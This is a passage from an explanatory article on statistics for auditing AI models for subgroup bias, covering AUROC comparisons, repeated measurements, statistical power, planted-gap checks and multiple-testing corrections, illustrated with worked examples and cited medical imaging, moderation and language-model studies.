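| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The groups' AUROCs average 0.67, but the overall AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, because the six cases form nine positive-negative pairs and the model misranks only the pair inside group B. The paper also shows that improving the ranking within a group can lower the overall AUROC. If the model scored group B's negative case 0.6 and its positive case 0.7, every group would have an AUROC of 1, but the overall AUROC would fall to 7/9 because B's negative case would outrank the positive cases in A and C. All three groups' AUROCs would then be above the overall AUROC, which cannot happen with accuracy.

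A t-test on individual people also needs one number per person. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes measures that can be calculated for one observation, such as an error, from those that need pairs of observations. AUROC needs pairs, so an auditor can't run the ordinary one-sample t-test on it.

Ranking across groups matters in practice because doctors usually apply one cut-off to all their patients. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, tested PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, on the records of 166,088 American patients. The AUROC within each ethnic group was nearly the same, at 0.781 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.777 for other patients. They also calculated a "group-level" AUROC for each group,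 using every pair of patients with at least one member from that group. This was 0.710 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.785 for the others, a gap of 0.075 instead of 0.004.

The new measure is harder to interpret than it appears from these numbers. Wang and colleagues also calculated a version that accounts for when patients developed the disease, and Hispanic or Latino patients scored higher on it than others, 0.841 against 0.775. Real differences in risk also affect the group-level measures, since it is easy to rank a sick person from a high-risk group above a healthy person from a low-risk one. The measures can show that a model ranks people differently across groups, but the auditor needs the separate cross-group comparisons to see which patients it ranks too high or too low.

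One common cause is that a model's scores are higher in one group than in another. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compares scoring methods on four tasks and finds cases where one method has the higher AUROC on every task but the lower AUROC on some mixtures of two tasks. Rescaling the scores separately for each task cut the largest difference between two tasks' score distributions from 0.79 to 0.08 for the median method, on a scale from 0 to 1, without changing any within-task AUROC. An auditor who looks only at AUROC within each group would miss such a difference in scale.

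Comparing error rates at a shared cut-off can reveal bias that a comparison with the overall score misses. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) measures sensitivity both with a separate cut-off for each subgroup and with a single cut-off for everybody. If sensitivity for a group is high with its own cut-off but low with the shared one, the model ranks the group's members well among themselves but gives them scores that don't suit the shared cut-off.

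### Repeated measurements of the same people

A t-test also assumes that the data points are independent. Several images of one patient are not, because a model that misreads one is more likely to misread the others. Nor are a language model's answers to slightly different versions of one question. Statisticians estimate the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

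Here m is the number of measurements per person, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. The effective sample size is the total number of measurements divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent measurements that would give the same information.

If the 40 cases in the worked example were four images from each of ten patients, with an ICC of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the effective sample size 16. The standard error would rise from 0.069 to 0.110. With ten patients, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 35 points worse to 15 points better, compared with 24 worse to 4 better if the cases were independent.

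Even a weak correlation between measurements of the same item matters when there are many of them. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied whether language models that judge code, online comments and meals become biased by their own earlier answers in the same conversation. Twelve models judged 63 items with and without such a history. This produced 8,387 bias scores, each measuring how much the history changed a model's answers to one item. A one-sample t-test of these scores against zero gave t = −15.68. But there were about 133 scores per item, and the ICC for items was 0.066, so the design effect was about 9.7. Temkit estimates that the scores carry as much information as about 870 independent ones.

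Dividing t by the square root of the design effect gives about −5, so the overall bias remains clear. The correction mattered more for the comments. The ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.0000001, but an interval that allowed for repeated items just included zero. The correction also mattered when Temkit compared conversations in which most earlier answers matched the right answer for the new item with conversations in which most didn't. Treating all the scores as independent gave t = 20.89, while using one paired difference for each of the 63 items gave t = 3.94.

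The figure of 870 is approximate. When Temkit resampled whole items, the interval for the overall effect was about twice as wide as the ordinary one, which implies an effective sample size of perhaps 2,000 to 3,000. But both calculations apply only to the 12 models in the study. Generalizing to other language models would also require allowing for variation between models, and the study's variance estimates would then give an effective sample size of only about 300.

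Ignoring repeated measurements within a group makes the standard error too small. In the example with ten patients, it would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to roughly 20%. A non-significant result would usually stay non-significant after correcting for this, but without the correction the auditor would report too narrow an interval and rule out gaps that are consistent with the data. The mistake is more serious in an equivalence test, where a model could pass only because the auditor counted the same patients several times.

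Ignoring the matching between measurements across groups has the opposite effect, as in the mFARM tests that treated versions of the same hospital case as separate patients. If a model's answers to two versions have a 0.9 correlation, the standard error of the average paired difference is about a third of what it would be for two separate sets of patients.

### Better comparisons

The simplest improvement is to compare the subgroup with everyone outside it. Welch's t-test does this without assuming that results vary equally in both groups:

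t = (s − r) / √(sd₁²/n₁ + sd₂²/n₂)

Here sd₁ and sd₂ are the standard deviations inside and outside the subgroup, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people.

The auditor can compare counts of right and wrong answers with Fisher's exact test. Given that the classifier made 300 errors in 2,000 cases, the test calculates how often 40 cases drawn at random would include a number of errors at least as unlikely as the number observed. The auditor can also use a two-proportion test, which usually calculates the standard error as if both groups had the same accuracy. The table shows the results for the 40-person subgroup.

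| Test | Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test | Subgroup against a fixed 85% | 0.16 |
| Welch's t-test | Subgroup against the other 1,960 people | 0.15 |
| Fisher's exact test | Subgroup against the other 1,960 people | 0.11 |
| Two-proportion test | Subgroup against the other 1,960 people | 0.07 |

None of the results is significant at the 5% level. The choice of method matters more here than the overlap with the overall score, because the subgroup is small and the t-tests and the two-proportion test rely on approximations that are rough for small samples. Fisher's test avoids those approximations, but it is somewhat cautious and gives false alarms less than 5% of the time. Auditors should choose both the test and the margin before they see the data.

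For AUROC, auditors can use DeLong's method, which estimates uncertainty from how consistently each positive case outranks the negative cases and each negative case falls below the positive ones. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses this method for subgroup comparisons of AUROC and uses two-proportion tests for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. The chest X-ray study instead resampled its data 10,000 times and subtracted one subgroup's AUROC from the other's each time.

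To check several groups at once, an auditor can use an omnibus test. For accuracy, the usual statistic is:

χ² = Σ nᵢ(sᵢ − S)² / (S(1 − S))

Squaring the gaps stops them from cancelling out. If each of the six groups with scores of 95% and 75% has 40 people, χ² is 18.8 and the p-value is 0.002, whereas the t-test on the list of scores gave a p-value of 1. This version requires groups that don't overlap, so an auditor of the Kids Help Phone tool would need a separate test for each characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity. The auditor would also need results for individual conversations and a method suited to F1.

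The same approach works for calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of risk predictions for heart transplant patients, fits a statistical model of calibration with and without a term for the patient's group. It then uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would.

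Omnibus tests can miss a problem that affects only one group. Suppose a classifier is right for 30 of 40 people in one group and for 35 of 40 in each of five others. The omnibus test gives a p-value of 0.52, while a two-proportion test of the first group against everyone else gives 0.04. The direct comparison is better if the auditor had a reason to worry about that group before seeing the data, but its p-value is misleading if the auditor picked the group because it had the lowest score.

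Permutation tests work with almost any measure. The auditor randomly shuffles the group labels thousands of times, recalculates the gap each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed gap. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that the simple version of this test can fail. It is exact only for the hypothesis that the two groups have identical distributions of features and outcomes, because shuffling makes the groups alike in every respect. An auditor usually wants to test only whether the model performs equally well for both groups, which may be true even if the groups differ in other ways.

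Suppose an auditor compares average errors in a group of 40 with those in a group of 1,960. The true averages are equal, but errors in the small group have twice the standard deviation. After shuffling, nearly everyone in each simulated group comes from the large group, so the shuffled gaps vary too little. A test at the 5% level would then give a false alarm about 31% of the time, according to DiCiccio and colleagues' formulas. If the small group's errors instead had half the standard deviation of the large group's, the test would almost never give a false alarm but would miss many real gaps.

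Their solution is to divide the gap by its standard error, recalculated after every shuffle, so the test compares Welch-type statistics instead of raw gaps. With enough data, this keeps the false alarm rate close to 5% even when the groups' results vary by different amounts. For AUROC, the standard error can come from DeLong's method. The simple version, which compares raw gaps, remains valid for accuracy because two groups with the same accuracy have the same variance. It can fail for false negative rates, where the uncertainty also depends on how many people in each group have the condition. DiCiccio and colleagues found that some open-source fairness software used permutation tests that were not valid for their stated purpose. An auditor should therefore check which version a package uses before relying on its p-value.

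## Whether the audit could have detected a gap that matters

If a test would almost certainly have detected any gap large enough to do harm, the three views of an audit lead to much the same decision. They lead to different decisions when the test had little chance of detecting such a gap. One view then clears the model, which is not much better than guessing, because a non-significant result barely changes the odds that the gap exists. The other two leave the question open. A reader who sees "no significant difference" therefore needs to know how much power the test had to detect a gap that would matter.

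### How many cases a gap requires

The test rejects the null hypothesis when the observed gap is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is g, the observed gaps from repeated samples scatter around g, and about 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to coincide with the cut-off:

g = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

For accuracy, or any other proportion, SE = √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the subgroup's true score and n is the number of cases. Substituting this and solving for n gives:

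n = 7.85 × p(1 − p) / g²

The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding those two values. If the classifier's true accuracy for the subgroup is 75%, ten points below its overall accuracy, n = 7.85 × 0.1875 / 0.01 ≈ 147. The auditor therefore needs about 150 people from the subgroup, nearly four times the 40 in the test set. Detecting a five-point gap would require about 500.

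With 40 people, a ten-point gap is 0.10 / 0.0685 = 1.46 standard errors, half a standard error short of the cut-off. About 31% of samples would still exceed the cut-off by chance, so the test's power is about 31%. An exact count gives 28%, because the number of correct answers must be a whole number and a shortfall is significant in the t-test only at 28 or fewer.

Solving for g instead of n gives the minimum detectable gap. The table assumes that overall accuracy and sensitivity are both 85% and that 20% of the subgroup have the condition the model is meant to detect. The formula gives only a rough estimate for the smallest groups.

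| People in the subgroup | Minimum detectable gap in accuracy | People with the condition | Minimum detectable gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 4 | about 60 points |
| 50 | 19 points | 10 | 44 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 20 | 31 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 100 | 12.5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.4 points | 400 | 5.7 points |

For the 40-person subgroup, the minimum detectable gap in accuracy is about 21 points. The classifier would have to be wrong in more than a third of the subgroup's cases for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

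The minimum detectable gap is larger than the smallest observed gap that would be significant. With 40 people, the smallest significant shortfall is 15 points, or 28 correct answers. But if the true shortfall were 15 points, only slightly more than half of samples would have 28 or fewer correct answers and so give a significant result. An auditor who reports the significance cut-off as the gap the test "could detect" overstates the test's power.

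### Error rates use only part of the subgroup

Accuracy is calculated from every case, but sensitivity uses only people who have the condition, and the false positive rate uses only people who don't. The right-hand columns of the table show how these smaller samples make gaps harder to detect. A subgroup of 500 is large enough to detect a five-point gap in accuracy, but it is no better for detecting a gap in sensitivity than a subgroup of 100 is for detecting one in accuracy.

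*KAISEN* calculates the minimum detectable gap from the number of positive cases in the smallest group. In its simulations, a test for a five-point gap in error rates had 9% power with 500 people per group, 26% with 2,000 and 73% with 8,000. No subgroup in its benchmark had 8,000 people. The same table gives a minimum detectable gap of 1.6 points for groups of 8,000, which is inconsistent with 73% power for a five-point gap, because a test that reliably detects 1.6 points would almost never miss five. One possible explanation is that the 1.6-point figure is based on everyone in the group, while the simulated power depends only on the positive cases.

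### Two groups, unequal sizes and a tolerance

Singh, Xia and colleagues adapted the sample-size method to fairness audits in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. Their formula compares two groups directly and allows for a tolerance:

n = 7.85 × (σ₁²/q + σ₂²/(1 − q)) / (g − tolerance)²

Here n is the total number of people, q is the share who come from group 1, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances for the two groups. The variance for accuracy is p(1 − p). For sensitivity, this is divided by the share of the group who have the condition, so if one person in five has it, the required sample is five times as large.

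The smaller group usually determines how precisely an audit can estimate the gap. In the worked example, the subgroup needs about 155 people, compared with 147 if the 1,960 people outside it added no uncertainty. Doubling the number of outsiders would therefore barely improve the precision. According to Singh and colleagues, an auditor who starts with no data should sample the groups in proportion to their standard deviations, which usually means fairly equal numbers.

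They illustrate this with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. It gave a positive prediction to 44.0% of white people and 34.8% of Black people. To detect a difference of that size, an auditor would need about 855 people divided almost equally between the groups. Black people made up only 7% of the data, so a random sample of both groups would have to include about 3,400. Even with the best division, an auditor would need 1,379 people to detect the 11-point gap in sensitivity and 6,540 to detect the three-point gap in the share of lower earners whom the model correctly identified.

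A tolerance increases the sample size needed, because the auditor has to show that the gap exceeds the tolerance and not just zero. With a two-point tolerance, the worked example would need about 230 people from the subgroup instead of 147. Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the unfairness of whatever the model replaces. Their formula uses the two-sided cut-off of 1.96, but the question here concerns only one direction, so 1.645 would be enough. The resulting sample is about a quarter larger than a 5% false alarm rate requires.

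### Groups too small for any result to count

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result would not be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits for decisions such as hiring, comparing the share of people inside and outside a group who get a favourable decision. It uses a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, updates this with the data, and concludes that the rates differ if the middle 95% of the resulting values for the gap excludes zero.

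If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions to show a significant disadvantage. If half are unfavourable, it needs nine. If 90% are unfavourable, no group with fewer than 35 members can show a significant disadvantage, even if every member gets an unfavourable decision. By chance, 35 unfavourable decisions in a row would happen about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction. An employer who rejects 90% of applicants could therefore reject all 30 applicants from one group without the test showing a significant disadvantage.

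The Bayesian test also gives more false alarms than its nominal 5% in some small groups. If the rate of unfavourable decisions is 30%, a group of ten people will have six or more by chance 4.7% of the time and none 2.8% of the time. The test counts both results as significant, so its false alarm rate is about 7.5%. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the starting assumption.

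A more important problem is that the procedure reports "no statistically significant violation" both for a group of ten, which is below the limit and could hardly have produced any other result, and for a group of 10,000 with no gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a training method that penalizes only statistically significant disparities, recommends calling groups below the limit "unresolved" and publishing their raw disparities, confidence intervals, sizes and minimum detectable gaps.

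### A moderation audit that depended on 12 clips

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. The original processed training data were never public, so they rebuilt the system from its description and code and ran it on 790 test clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 in a language the detection software couldn't identify.

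The false positive rate depends only on the 200 clips that were actually safe: 142 Vietnamese, 46 English and 12 unidentified. The classifier wrongly flagged four of the 46 English clips (8.7%) and two of the 12 unidentified ones (16.7%). The gap between these two rates is 7.97 points, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.59. Flagging one more unidentified clip would have doubled the gap to about 16 points, and flagging one fewer would have nearly eliminated it.

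In a simulation, this comparison had about 11% power. It would have needed a true gap of 36 to 41 points to reach 80% power. The comparison between Vietnamese and English was better but still weak, with 80% power only if the classifier wrongly flagged 27% to 30% of safe Vietnamese clips. The test set is fixed, so Subasi and Chudziak could not add clips to settle the question.

They looked instead for differences earlier in the system, where they could use all 790 clips. Before classification, the system cuts off each clip's speech and on-screen text after 64 word pieces, the fragments into which software splits words. Vietnamese text needs 6.9% more pieces per character than English. A typical Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text and a typical English clip 76.2%, a difference that remained significant after correction for several tests (p = 0.042). In a second check, they found that the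 part of the network that processes text encodes a clip's language group, but they detected no such encoding in the part that processes video.

These results show that the system reads less of a Vietnamese clip than of an English one, but not that it makes worse decisions about Vietnamese clips, since the video may usually be enough to decide correctly. Subasi and Chudziak acknowledge this and note that retraining with a higher limit would help to settle the question. Their approach is still useful to an auditor with few cases, because it identifies a specific cause to investigate that the 12 clips could never have revealed, and the limit is easy to change.

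### Power calculated from the observed gap

The two power figures in the moderation audit are not equally informative. The 11% is the probability of a significant result if the true gap equals the observed gap of 7.97 points. Statisticians call this observed power, and it adds nothing to the p-value. If z is the observed gap divided by its standard error, then:

observed power ≈ probability that a standard normal variable is below |z| − 1.96

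The p-value also depends only on z, so each p-value corresponds to one value of observed power. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, 0.16 to about 30%, and 0.59 to about 8%. The simulated 11% differs from that 8% only because these approximations are rough with 12 clips. Every non-significant result has observed power below about 50%, so an auditor who reports low observed power only repeats that the result was not significant.

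Observed power can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose one audit has a p-value of 0.06 and observed power of 47%, and another has a p-value of 0.60 and observed power of 8%. An auditor who believes that higher power makes a non-significant result more reassuring would prefer the first result, even though its data are stronger evidence of a gap.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called using power calculations to interpret a completed experiment "fundamentally flawed". Later writers disagree about how far this criticism extends. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the power of a single test, calculated from its own observed effect, is usually uninformative, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey against every use of observed effects. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) adds that doing a power calculation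 before or after a study does not by itself determine whether the calculation is valid. According to the University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS*, a web page on statistical errors, some power calculations made after a study can legitimately help to plan a future one but cannot describe the power of the study that supplied the data.

The auditor should choose the gap for the power calculation because a gap of that size would do harm, not because it turned up in the data. The worked example can mislead because it uses a ten-point gap, which is also the observed gap. The power of 28% is informative only if the auditor has an independent reason to care about ten-point gaps. If five points would already be harmful, the relevant power is about 10%.

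A confidence interval is still better once the data are in, because it reflects both the sample size and the result. vgherard (2024), in *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, considers the detectable effect size a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a non-significant result, but prefers confidence intervals because their meaning is clear: they contain the true value at a known rate. The two are closely related, since the minimum detectable gap is about 1.4 times the distance from the middle of a 95% interval to either end. Power is most useful for planning an audit, and for judging a published one that reports group sizes and a verdict but no interval.

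### 133 medical imaging models

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports its non-significant results with a figure that lets readers judge them. The team trained 133 models to recognize disease in chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, using more than 700,000 images from ten public datasets. The 117 chest X-ray models cover 13 findings, such as pneumonia and fractures. Two American hospitals, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, had recorded patients' race.

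For each model, they subtracted the lowest AUROC of any racial group from the highest. To estimate how large this difference would be by chance alone, they drew 1,000 random samples of patients, keeping each patient's images together, and recorded how far each group's AUROC moved from its original value. They also used these changes to calculate a critical value, above which an observed difference is significant before correcting for the number of tests.

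None of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC within either hospital. The table gives the medians across models.

| Hospital | Observed AUROC difference | Difference expected by chance | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| Stanford | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

At Beth Israel Deaconess, a typical model could have shown a difference of 0.08, a substantial gap for a medical test, without reaching significance. The true difference would have to be even larger for the test to detect it with 80% power, for the same reason that the 40-person subgroup's minimum detectable gap exceeds its significance cut-off. Lotfinia and colleagues state that a non-significant difference "has not been shown to be absent" and recommend an equivalence test in larger groups.

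False positive rates, by contrast, differed significantly by race for 107 of the 117 models at Beth Israel Deaconess, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models at Stanford, with a median of six. Each model flags an image when its score passes a threshold that is the same for all patients. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that the groups differ at this threshold and not in how well the models rank their images. The evidence for the threshold difference is strong, but the evidence for equal ranking is much weaker because the test could easily have missed an AUROC gap of 0.05.

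They found no significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital, but sensitivity probably does differ, and there were too few X-rays with each finding for the test to confirm it. If one group's scores are lower overall, as they suggest, a shared threshold should give that group both fewer false positives and more missed findings. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, sensitivity was typically 50% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% for white patients.

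#### Checking the test itself

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked how often their test gives false alarms. They shuffled the race labels among patients 100 times, so that any difference between groups was due to chance, and tested two sets of 13 models each time. A sound test should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. They compared their method with one that treats every image as independent, even when several come from the same patient.

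| Measure | False alarms when resampling patients | False alarms when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

For false positive rates, counting images would have found a significant racial difference in about half of all comparisons where none existed.

To check whether the test could detect a real difference, they then added random noise to the model's scores for the smallest of the shuffled groups. With moderate noise, the median AUROC difference between groups was 0.042, and the test was significant 25% of the time. With twice the noise, the median difference was 0.078, and the test was significant 64% of the time. These tests used patients from both hospitals and did not correct for the number of models. The tests within a single hospital had fewer patients and corrected for the number of models,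 so they would have missed differences of this size more often.

#### Nine earlier studies

Lotfinia and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 22 published studies, nine of which gave enough figures to test. Only one of 34 differences in AUROC between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or false positive rate. For the 21 of these that came from chest X-ray studies, they adjusted for repeated images of the same patients, and 16 remained significant.

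Whether an AUROC difference was significant depended heavily on group size. The one significant difference was 0.014, between men and women in a dataset with at least 17,743 images of each. A difference of 0.15 between skin tones was not significant in a dermatology study whose smaller group had 207 images.

The test used for this comparison also had limited power. In simulations where one group's AUROC was 0.10 lower than the others', it typically detected the difference 71% of the time with the usual variance formula and 37% of the time with a more cautious one. The usual formula gave false alarms up to 31% of the time, so the cautious one is safer for claiming a difference. But because the cautious formula typically missed a gap of this size more often than it found it, a non-significant result from it is a poor basis for claiming that AUROC does not differ.

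### Planting a gap to see whether the test finds it

In a planted-gap check, the auditor inserts a difference of known size into the data, for example by adding noise to one group's scores, and counts how often the test detects it. This is useful when the analysis is too complicated for a simple power formula.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used the method in a study of social bias in ten language models. Each test item has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped version of a sentence, and a score from 0 to 1 shows which version a model finds more likely, with 0.5 as neutral. Kumar wanted to know whether scores fall when the items are in another language, and by more than they change when the English is merely reworded. To measure the power of his test, he proceeded as follows:

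1. Score the English items and reworded versions of the same items, where the true shift should be zero.
2. Choose one of the 30 combinations of model and rewording at random, and raise its scores by a known amount.
3. Run the full test on all 30 combinations, including the correction for many tests.
4. Record whether the test flags the altered combination and whether it flags any of the other 29.
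5. Repeat this 200 times for each size of shift.

With about 360 items, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, a shift of 0.04 in 70% and a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. It gave no false alarms in 34,800 tests of unaltered combinations. The average drops from English that Kumar observed ranged from 0.007 for Spanish to 0.030 for Hindi, so most were in the range that the test often misses. The finding that no model had a significant drop in Spanish is therefore weak evidence about any one model. Kumar calculates that detecting a shift of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 850 items per language, even without the correction for many tests. He also warns that the significant drops probably overstate the true ones, because when power is low, a drop is more likely to reach significance if chance has exaggerated it.

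An auditor could do the same for the classifier, which is right about 85% of the time outside the subgroup. The auditor could draw 40 cases at random from outside the subgroup and change 12% of the correct answers to wrong ones, which lowers the expected accuracy to about 75%. If the auditor repeated this thousands of times, the t-test would detect the ten-point gap about 28% of the time.

A planted gap tests only the steps that come after it. Kumar describes three programming mistakes that can hide bias without any warning, such as reading a dataset's labels backwards so that stereotyped sentences count as counter-stereotyped. When he put the labelling mistakes back into his own code, every drop stopped being significant. His planted shift would not have exposed them, because he added it after scoring, so the test would have detected it even with the labels reversed. Changing the input is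 a more complete check. Kumar put a sentence before each item asserting that stereotypes are true, and the English scores rose for all ten models, as they should. But the average rise was only 0.013, and the test detected it in only four models.

### Ways to gain power

The direct remedy is to oversample the small group, which means collecting more cases from it. If the 40-person subgroup makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 7,500 people to include 150 of its members, while an auditor who recruits from the subgroup needs only 110 more. This assumes that the new people resemble the members whom the model will serve. If they all come from one specialist clinic, the auditor will measure only the gap at that clinic. Oversampling also changes the overall score, because the subgroup's results count for more, so the auditor should either reweight the data or compare the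 subgroup with everyone outside it.

**Using cases without known answers.** In medicine, labelling a case with the correct answer is often expensive because a specialist has to read the record. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) combine a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. Within each group, they use the labelled cases to learn how the true answer relates to the model's score and to other information, such as age and insurance. They then predict the missing answers and calculate the error rates from the predictions.

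The method was tested on a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using only the labelled patients, it reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps in error rates by at least 43.5%. If it reduced the variance for the 40-person subgroup by the same proportion, the subgroup's results would be as precise as those from about 70 people, and the power to detect a ten-point gap would rise from about 30% to about 50%.

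The method assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of all patients, or of each group. If doctors had labelled mainly the difficult cases, the auditor would have to correct for that. How the auditor predicts the missing answers also matters. An older method assumes a particular mathematical relation between scores and answers. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated data that broke this assumption, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labelled cases, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000. It also underestimated the gap, so more data would have made an auditor more confident in a wrong estimate. Gao and Gronsbell's own method avoids this problem, but its intervals were also too narrow when the smallest group had about 40 labelled cases, so the 40-person subgroup is about as small as the method can handle.

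An auditor can pool data by merging small groups or combining several sites, which works if the gap is about the same in each. Suppose the auditor merges the 40-person subgroup with 110 people from another group for whom the classifier is 85% accurate. The merged group's expected accuracy is 82.3%, only 2.7 points below the overall score. The test has about 14% power to detect that gap, half what it had with the subgroup alone, even though the sample is nearly four times as large. Adjusting each group's estimate towards the average is a milder form of pooling and depends on a weaker version of the same assumption.

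Combining sites can also create differences that no single site has. When Lotfinia and colleagues analyzed all their chest X-ray patients together, the racial difference in AUROC was significant for 40 of the 117 models, but for none within either hospital. Every Hispanic or Latino patient came from Beth Israel Deaconess, and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. Some of the 40 differences may still be real, because the combined analysis had more patients and therefore more power, but the combined data can't show which.

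Some tests can detect gaps that others miss in the same data. *FairTree* (2026) compares ways of finding groups for which a model makes larger errors, including a fluctuation test, which checks whether errors change systematically with a characteristic such as age. In simulations with moderate differences, a permutation test had almost no power, while the fluctuation test detected some of them. With 500 cases, the fluctuation test kept high power even when the smaller group made up 20% of the sample. Another tool, SliceLine, found nothing in any of 24 conditions at its default setting. An auditor who uses a weak test can therefore miss a gap even with a reasonable sample. Checking before the audit whether the test finds a deliberately planted gap would reveal this weakness.

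None of these methods helps much if a group has only a few dozen members in the whole population. For such groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends evidence about how the system reaches its decisions, which features it uses, how a protected characteristic could affect the outcome, and how the organization uses the system in practice. The TikTok classifier's 64-piece text limit and the effect of melanin on a light sensor are both evidence of this kind. Each gives an auditor a specific reason to doubt a non-significant result, though neither proves that a model works worse for a small group.

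## What happens when many subgroups and measures are tested

An audit of ten subgroups on two measures, such as accuracy and sensitivity, involves 20 tests. If the classifier worked equally well for everyone and the tests were independent, each would have a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real subgroups overlap, which usually lowers this figure somewhat, but audits can also be much larger. Wang points out that auditors may also try several decision thresholds and model versions, and that 100 independent tests would produce about five false alarms on average.

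Testing many subgroups and measures raises the chance that at least one test will wrongly flag a fair model as biased. Statisticians reduce this risk by making each test stricter, but stricter tests are also more likely to miss real bias.

### Three corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose an auditor tests six subgroups. F is the 40-person subgroup from the worked example, with its p-value of 0.16.

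| Subgroup | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.160 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the first five results are significant at the 5% level.

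The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, six, and uses the result, 0.0083, as the threshold for each. Only A remains significant. The probability of at least one false alarm, known as the family-wise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the six individual rates, so it is at most 5% even if the subgroups overlap.

In Holm's method, the auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6. If that result is significant, the auditor compares the next smallest with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first non-significant result. A and B are significant, and C is not. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, because once the auditor has correctly rejected one null hypothesis, at most five true ones remain to cause a false alarm.

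The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Each cut-off is 5% multiplied by the p-value's rank and divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its cut-off, here D's, and declares that result and all those above it in the table significant. C is therefore significant even though its p-value is above its own cut-off. The procedure finds four differences, compared with one for Bonferroni, but it allows more false alarms. Wang notes that it is most reliable when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

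### Why a correction makes it easier to clear a model

With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance cut-off to 0.0025. By the approximate formula, the power to detect a ten-point gap in the 40-person subgroup then falls from about 31% to about 6%. An exact calculation gives a larger drop, from 28% to about 1%, because the t-test is now significant only if the classifier gets 23 or fewer cases right, instead of 28 or fewer. An auditor who began with even odds on a ten-point gap would still have almost even odds after a non-significant result. Reaching 80% power would take about 280 people from the subgroup, compared with about 150 for a single test.

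Correcting for multiple tests reduces false findings of bias, but it also makes real bias easier to miss when an auditor uses non-significant results to clear a model. Pall and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction before concluding that their diabetes model performed comparably for men and women. The mFARM fairness score also uses Bonferroni and treats every non-significant gap as zero, so correcting for more groups can only raise a model's score.

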